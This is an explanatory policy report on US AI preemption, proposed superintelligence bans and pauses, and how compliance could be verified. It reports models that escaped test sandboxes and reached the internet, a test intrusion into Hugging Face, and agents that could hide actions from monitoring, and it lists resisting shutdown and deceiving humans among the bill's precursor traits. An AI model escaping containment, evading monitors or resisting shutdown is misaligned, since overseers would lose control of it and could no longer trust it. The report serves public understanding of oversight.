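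The word "new" is ambiguous. A court could read it as sparing existing laws, but Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), said the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill's federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 limits state rules on catastrophic risk for any AI developer. If a developer built a dangerous model with less compute, neither the states nor the act would require it to publish a safety framework.

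The bill could also leave a gap in regulation, because it sets no delay for the block on state law but gives large developers a year to publish their first federal framework. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements were ready. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post about the bill, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the block on state rules could remain in force. Adding a sentence to the bill that links the two would fix this.

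On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks from some companies when the FRONTIER Act does not. An example would be a company that earns $600 million a year, has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework because its revenue is above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act does not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion.

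If Section 9(b) displaced SB 53 in full, as the sponsors intended in July, California could no longer enforce its rule and the company would not need a framework. Under floor preemption, California's rule would stand because it protects people more than the federal rule does, so the company would still have to publish one.

The laws can be harder to compare when each is stricter in some respects. SB 53 covers this company when the federal rule does not, but its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal 72 hours. If judges compared the laws rule by rule, California would keep its framework requirement and lose its deadline. Judges who compared whole laws would have to decide which was more protective overall, and companies and states would probably spend years arguing about it. Trahan has not yet published the wording that would settle this.

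### The case for one national standard

Like the Trump administration, the industry objects to 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued this at a Washington event on 1 December. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that small businesses suffer most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

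These problems are real, because a rule can be sensible by itself and still conflict with another state's rule, and a large company can afford lawyers that a small one cannot. It also makes sense to license auditors once, at the federal level, rather than in each state. Another argument for federal law is that an AI catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

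CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If the effect on adoption is half as large, this revenue would also fall by roughly half.

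The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 of them in 2025, by CCIA's count, and only a few deal with frontier developers. The case for uniformity is strongest where a small business faces many inconsistent rules on the products it sells. It is much weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place most of their duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue and differ mainly in their deadlines and paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would preempt laws like these and leave most state rules on products alone, so it would do little for the small businesses that Schruers described.

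Floor preemption would also give the industry less than it wants, because companies would still have to check whether each state had a stronger rule. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC reasonably argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and companies would get something close to a single standard. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that worked as a ceiling.

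Letting states go first allows Congress to see what works. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required safety plans and incident reports, but it failed in the state senate after the White House told the senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He criticised the June draft's three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose limit on state laws has no end date.

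### Congress after the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was a prominent issue in the campaign. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

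From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote and be able to summon company executives to testify. That makes a new moratorium on state AI laws very unlikely. It also strengthens Trahan's position with Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him if he won't accept her changes, which also include audits of companies that use AI to build new models. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat.

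Passing a law is much harder. If Republicans try to block a bill in the Senate, the Democrats need four Republican votes to reach 60. If Trump vetoes it, they need two-thirds of both houses, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, which he considers vital for global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

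Democrats might attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the yearly defence bill, or agree to preempt state laws in exchange for audits and a power to suspend models. That trade is harder now that Trahan proposes to preempt only the weaker state laws, because the industry and the White House would gain less. Trump is even less likely to sign Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

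States face fewer obstacles than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and any of those could copy SB 53 or SB 315 within a few months. Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. At the December event, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

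## Who has called for a pause or a ban, and what would each proposal forbid?

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 is the strictest AI proposal before Congress. It follows calls for restraint that began with the open letter of March 2023. Some people have called for a halt, while others, mostly people who run or work at AI companies, have called for the means to slow down. Hardly any of the proposals would take away a product that people already use.

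### The 2023 letter

More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but no laboratory stopped training. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter included no method for verifying it.

Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom", in which any company that stopped alone would fall behind the others.

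Executives have since described much the same problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes both statements. Both men may well have meant it, but no company will stop if each waits for the others to stop first.

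### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition only on superintelligence, meaning AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A model that outperformed every living mathematician but could not run a building project would fall outside that definition. The statement sets no limit on ordinary frontier models, so a company could keep releasing better chatbots and still comply.

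This probably helps explain why such different people signed. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban.

The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether its conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, have been met. A ban on *developing* superintelligence also needs a warning threshold some way short of the forbidden system, because nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it. The statement doesn't set one, but the Sanders–Casar bill does, and most of the arguments about the bill are about where that threshold falls.

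### Proposals for slowing down

In July 2026 staff at AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". The other two steps are harder because competitors who agree to slow down risk an antitrust case, and global cooperation needs governments.

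In October a group that included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a more detailed plan, which the Greek technology site InfoCom summarised. They signed as individuals. They worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research produces years of progress in months. They argue that governments should first be able to see it coming. Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would have to report what share of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and how much they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions.

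The group also wants governments to be able to limit how fast capabilities grow, and to monitor high-stakes experiments with the power to stop them. Under a growth limit, if a government allowed twice the previous year's progress and a company's new model showed four times as much, the company would have to hold the model back. The limit would depend on a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate, and existing tests go out of date quickly.

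The same paper acknowledges that the explosion may never happen, because computing hardware could run short or research could bring diminishing returns. That uncertainty is a large part of the case for creating ways to slow or stop AI development without using them yet.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow sharply later. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to be head of safety at the US government's testing institute, but he speaks only for himself.

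Miotti rejects pacing because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same danger. He is right if nobody uses the extra time to learn how to control such a system, but Amodei and Christiano think somebody probably would.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development". Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 but weakened it in February 2026, which supports Sanders's argument that voluntary pledges are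 unreliable.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two cover different systems.

The ban applies to superintelligence, and the sponsors narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. In the later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, a system had to exceed human performance across *most* domains. The early definition arguably covers a model that equals a competent professional in 30 fields out of 100, and the later one does not. The sponsors don't specify in either summary which humans they mean. A model needs far less ability to beat the average adult than to beat the best specialist, which is the standard in the Future of Life Institute's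 statement.

A system also counts as superintelligence if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Such a system could therefore be illegal even if it were poor at most human work.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. That threshold is a tenth of California's. A cluster of 25,000 chips would reach it in under 12 days, compared with 116 days for California's. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is low enough to include models that were at the frontier in early 2023.

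During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job.) The ban on modification could also prevent safety fixes. If a developer found that a released model was giving dangerous medical advice, the obvious repair would be to retrain it, which would be illegal by The Standard's account.

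The pause would have no fixed end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, so an administration could prolong it by hiring slowly. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

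The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, along with the assets and intellectual property involved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some could be banned from the industry for 10 years. The FRONTIER Act's maximum prison term is 10 years, for people who wilfully break an order. The Sanders–Casar penalties also cover recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a known serious risk. A manager might be guilty if she approved a training run after her staff had warned that the model would probably break the law.

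### Does the ban already cover existing models?

The warning line is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A system that shows even one of them is illegal, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill in a libertarian magazine. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Put together, the accounts by Reason, Roll Call and Crowell & Moring appear to give all six:

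- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting into secured computer systems without authorisation
- helping somebody to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
- continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down

The bill could cover models like those that do the main part of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the increase. According to Reason, people could debate whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that can "automate" the work, and its sponsors say in their press release that current models do.

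A defence lawyer would reply that the bill refers to automating the *process* of research, and that a model that does a quarter of the tasks while people set the priorities has automated only parts of it. This argument might succeed, because American courts usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

It would be much harder to defend the models that broke into Hugging Face. They entered a secured system without authorisation, and no adverb in the bill's wording would exempt them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for that test, so its lawyers could argue that the version customers use does not display the trait. That argument works only if the law applies to the model with its safeguards on, and a law about capacity would more naturally apply to the model without them.

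The trait of deceiving humans could cover the most systems, because almost any language model can bluff in a card game or play a dishonest character in a story. Read literally, the ban might then cover small models that people have downloaded to their own computers, and the word "possess" would make the owners liable too. The sponsors surely don't intend this. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

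The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of superintelligence. The sponsors presumably intend existing models to have those capabilities removed rather than be destroyed. But nobody knows how to remove such an ability reliably without making a model worse at legitimate programming, and the sponsors' intentions offer little protection to a person facing 20 years in prison. As written, the ban probably covers some current frontier models. Requiring a trait to reach a measured level before the ban applies would fix most of this.

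### Support in Congress and the companies

Some AI company employees back the bill under their own names. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

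The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an American campaign group that might be expected to support the bill, praised its sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". Roll Call reports that others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause in America without an international agreement. The bill makes such agreements US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

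Both versions are still in committee and will lapse in January. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original sponsor, wants the new Democratic majority, on its first day, to take up a pause and a ban. Casar has begun to discuss a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That bill would need to define the term better, since Reason points out that the current bill uses it once without a definition.

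Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a separate bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Khanna asked for something milder, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

In March, Sanders introduced an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Companies could keep training models in existing data centres, but they would eventually run short of computing power. Bannon also opposes data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which makes this one of the few subjects on which he and Sanders are allies.

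### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI has campaigned among British parliamentarians since 2024, and by December 2025 more than 100 of them supported it. The statement they signed warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. An MP could sign it and still oppose a ban, so the number of signatories measures support for an AI law.

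The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further on 8 September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. It has cross-party support, and Miotti calls it the first of its kind in the world. The bill is separate from Sobel's amendment on shutting down data centres, which the government rejected. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time, and the government has not produced its own AI bill.

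ControlAI has also given a draft bill to US congressional offices of both parties. It would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". That describes his fear well but would be a poor legal test, because a developer who believed its system was controllable would believe it was obeying the law, and the first clear evidence that the system was uncontrollable might come too late.

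### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would trigger it | Who would decide | What would end it | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | An agreement between companies, or a government moratorium | The companies first, then governments | The passing of at least six months | Governments, if the companies refused |
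| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Adoption by governments | Nobody named | A decision to lift it, after scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Amodei's essay | Nothing outright | Agreement on a slower pace | The companies, and governments for global cooperation | The participants' own decision | Nobody; evaluators inside the companies would observe |
| October 2026 paper | Progress above a set rate, and experiments that officials stop | Signs that AI is speeding up research | Governments | A government decision | Governments, with auditors inside the companies |
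| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | What a system can do | Congress, with a new department applying the definition | Another Act of Congress | The department and the courts |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training or changing models above 10^25 operations, and releasing new ones | The bill becoming law | Congress | A fully staffed department with rules in place | The department and the courts |
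| Data centre moratorium | Building new AI data centres | The bill becoming law | Congress | A later law on AI's dangers | The federal government |
| Sobel's bill | Developing superintelligence in Britain | The bill becoming law | Parliament | Another Act of Parliament | British authorities |

Suppose a solicitor in Leeds uses a chatbot every day to summarise contracts. She could have kept using it during the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since the signatories wanted developers to spend that time making existing systems safer and more accurate. A ban on superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute defines it, would not affect her either. Under Amodei's plan, she might wait longer for the next version.

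The Sanders–Casar pause would let her keep the version she has, although its American developer could not improve it. The ban on precursor traits might remove it. If the chatbot runs on a model that can break into secured systems, its developer would commit an offence by continuing to operate it, and she could lose the service even though she works in England. Under the Commons committee's plan, a regulator could also suspend a service, but only after finding a risk that nobody could control.

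### How the governments answered

On 22 September, the day before the bill's introduction, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so he may have meant only that he would encourage AI in general. But his Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary reviews of new models, rules out compulsory licensing before a new model's release, and the bill would require that kind of approval.

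Vice President Vance sounded more sympathetic when he told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti cites this as a sign of momentum towards a ban. But Vance's remark seems to let the companies decide whether they are building Frankenstein, and the White House accord also leaves that judgment to them.

The British government has come closest to answering the campaigners with Narayan's claim that the country has in effect already banned superintelligence. The claim is legally doubtful, but it suggests that Narayan, a minister, does not think a ban is foolish. Burnham's four guardrails include independent checks on developers, which puts his position closer to Amodei's than to Sobel's.

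### Public opinion

Polls in the UK and the US have found majorities for a pause or a ban, but campaigners paid for some of the most relevant polls, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of profound risks to society. It then asked whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes. At about the same time Rethink Priorities, a research group, put a more balanced question to 2,444 Americans and found a narrow majority in favour, with 51% for a pause and 25% against.

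The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, shortly before it published its statement. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Because the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, it fits the institute's conditional prohibition better than the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

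YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain for ControlAI in January 2025. It found that 60% supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", while 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The more popular measure is close to what the Commons committee now proposes.

All four polls predate the Hugging Face intrusion, which has probably made people more worried. They also measure what people tell pollsters, which may differ from what they vote on. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites figures showing that Americans voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

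## Would a pause work?

A pause of a few weeks can work, and OpenAI and Anthropic each tried one in 2026. A pause long enough to solve the harder safety problems would probably take years, and no company or country could sustain one alone without a rival overtaking it. Much of the argument is therefore about China and whether anyone could tell if another country or company was cheating.

### The argument for stopping

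The case for a pause needs four claims to be true:

1. Advanced AI could do some kinds of harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers are getting better at building powerful models faster than they are getting better at controlling them.
3. No company can slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it.
4. A halt would buy time, and people would use the time well.

The claim about irreversible harm is easy to accept, because nobody can recall an open-weight model or revive the victims of an engineered virus. The accidents of 2026 were milder, and if all future ones were too, learning from mistakes would have smaller downsides than stopping. People who want a pause worry about a severe accident that can't be undone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes a pause, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP.

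There is good evidence that control of AI models is lagging behind their capabilities. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they act as they do. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two reviewers had not verified the fixes.

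Competition is less of an obstacle than the argument implies, at least to a short pause, since two leading companies slowed down without waiting for the others. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals on a partisan site. A company can probably recover from falling a few weeks behind a rival, but not a few years. Amodei says only a law can ensure that most companies comply.

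The hardest claim to test is that people would use the time well. The companies' pauses are the best evidence so far.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) that prepares models for deployment. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

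OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This 11-day pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws, restricted internet access and restarted on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October.

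Anthropic's pause is longer but covers less. In November it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Amodei said in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) that no incident prompted the delay. The company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

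UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the time for safety and security work. Dozens of engineers have moved to this work from improving the models' abilities, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that it will offset some of the delay.

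The companies seem to have used the time well, but for engineering fixes. Engineers can find and close a hole in a sandbox in 11 days, but nobody has shown that researchers would learn how to give a model aims it reliably keeps during a pause of any length. That research also needs capable models to study, which is presumably why Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

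Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it delayed pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a programmer, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pretraining delay therefore had little effect on customers or revenue, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a pause that seriously harmed its business.

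### Would China carry on?

Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if China carried on at full speed, a six-week American delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and a one-year halt would use up all of it. Chinese developers would then face the same unsolved safety problems.

This is a large part of why Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He proposes slowing down in the US while making it harder for China to catch up. He wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres remotely, protect model parameters from theft, and crack down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). A longer lead would give American companies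 more time to spend on safety.

Distillation is another reason to think that a pause would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. Chinese developers that learn partly from American models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Nobody knows how much this would slow China.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says he thinks export controls can't give America nearly enough time to make the risk very small. He expects that to take many years of slower development. America's lead is much shorter than that, so it would probably need China's agreement. He proposes that American developers pause as soon as possible to show that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China is determined to race anyway, he proposes that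 the developers resume, as slowly as they can without losing.

A pause during talks would put at risk America's lead, which is the main thing it has to bargain with. Because the pause would be reversible, America would lose only the part of the lead that eroded while the talks went on. Three months of talks might be a reasonable gamble, but nine months could erase the whole lead.

The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is. If another year of careful work would solve most of it, Amodei's plan might be enough. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

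### How could anyone check?

An agreement with a rival is only useful if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Frontier training is easier to monitor than most software work because it needs so much equipment. The 10^26 run described earlier takes 25,000 chips about 116 days, and a building with that many chips uses a lot of electricity.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare production records with the chips each country declares, then visit data centres to check serial numbers. Satellite images and electricity use could help them find undeclared sites. One of the bills Amodei supports would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. The bill's purpose is export control, but the tracking would also help with the counting.

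Next they would check what the chips are doing. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which can perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in 116 days, and the operator declares that all those operations went to answering customers' questions. An inspector who knows only the number of chips can't tell whether a quarter of the chips were secretly training a model that just reached 10^26 operations.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how a model was trained in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep records of the training run that produced it. An inspector could then repeat a small part of the run to check the records. The inspector would need trusted equipment, and the developer would need to be sure that the inspector wouldn't steal the model.

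*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. They include security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If several are used at once, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these technologies.

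*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), one of the deals Lifland suggests, proposes a stricter plan. A coalition led by the US and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At the rate used in the earlier example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small private cluster could hardly break the rule by itself.

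Some things would remain very hard to check:

- chips that smugglers or governments hid before the count began
- a run that a developer splits between many small sites
- reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when serving customers
- new ideas for training models more efficiently, which a researcher can work out with very little equipment

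Domestic checks are easier, because a government can send people into a company's offices. The METR and Redwood review shows that outsiders with access can find serious problems. It also shows that somebody has to return to check whether the company fixed them.

### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had been halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. If the gain were exactly threefold, a training run of 10^26 operations would achieve after two years what had taken 9 × 10^26 at the start. A company could therefore stay within a cap of 10^26 operations and still release steadily better models.

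Cheating also becomes easier, by the same arithmetic. The last column of this table shows how many of the same chips a developer would need to run for 116 days to match the original 10^26 model.

| Years after the cap begins | What 10^26 operations achieve, in starting-year operations | Operations needed to match the original model | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 25,000 |
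| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8,300 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 100 |

It would be difficult to hide 25,000 chips, but 100 would fit in a small room. Better chips would reduce the numbers further.

To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by three every year. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow this, since it lets an official adjust its threshold annually. But a falling cap would soon cover universities and small companies, and after five years inspectors would be looking for clusters of a size that thousands of organisations own. Progress may also depart from the past trend, because a real halt to frontier work might slow the discovery of better methods, while AI systems that do research might speed it up.

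A pause could limit what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A capability limit would avoid the efficiency problem, but not the delay before anyone can test a model. A workable pause would probably need both, with a compute cap to determine which runs need permission and tests during training to determine which have to stop.

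### Would there be a jump afterwards?

If chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, the first model built afterward could be far stronger than the last one built before the pause. People who study AI policy call this an overhang.

Suppose a two-year ban prohibits training runs above 10^26 operations, while the efficiency of training methods and the compute available for the largest run each triple every year. When the ban ends, a company can do a run nine times as large with methods nine times as efficient, so its new model gets the equivalent of 81 times the old limit in one step. Without the ban, the company would have reached the same point at about the same date, but it would have built several models along the way, and people could have learned from each of them.

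This result depends mostly on the assumptions. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to train larger models, and they might buy fewer if they couldn't. Many improvements in training come from large-scale experiments, which the ban would prevent. If both rates fell to one and a half times a year, the jump would be about fivefold. But demand for existing chatbots would sustain chip sales, and Anthropic's small-scale research during its own delay shows that researchers can keep finding new ideas.

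A government could also lift the ban gradually. It might triple the cap every six months and require tests at each stage, so that developers would still build the intermediate models. Accumulation is therefore a good argument against a pause that ends suddenly on a fixed date, as the 2023 letter's six months could have done, but a much weaker one against a pause with a planned exit.

### Medicine and cyber defence

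Amodei was a biologist before he worked on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he joined the field because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up the search for treatments. If he is right, some people will die because of a delay, so the delay would have to improve safety enough to justify those deaths.

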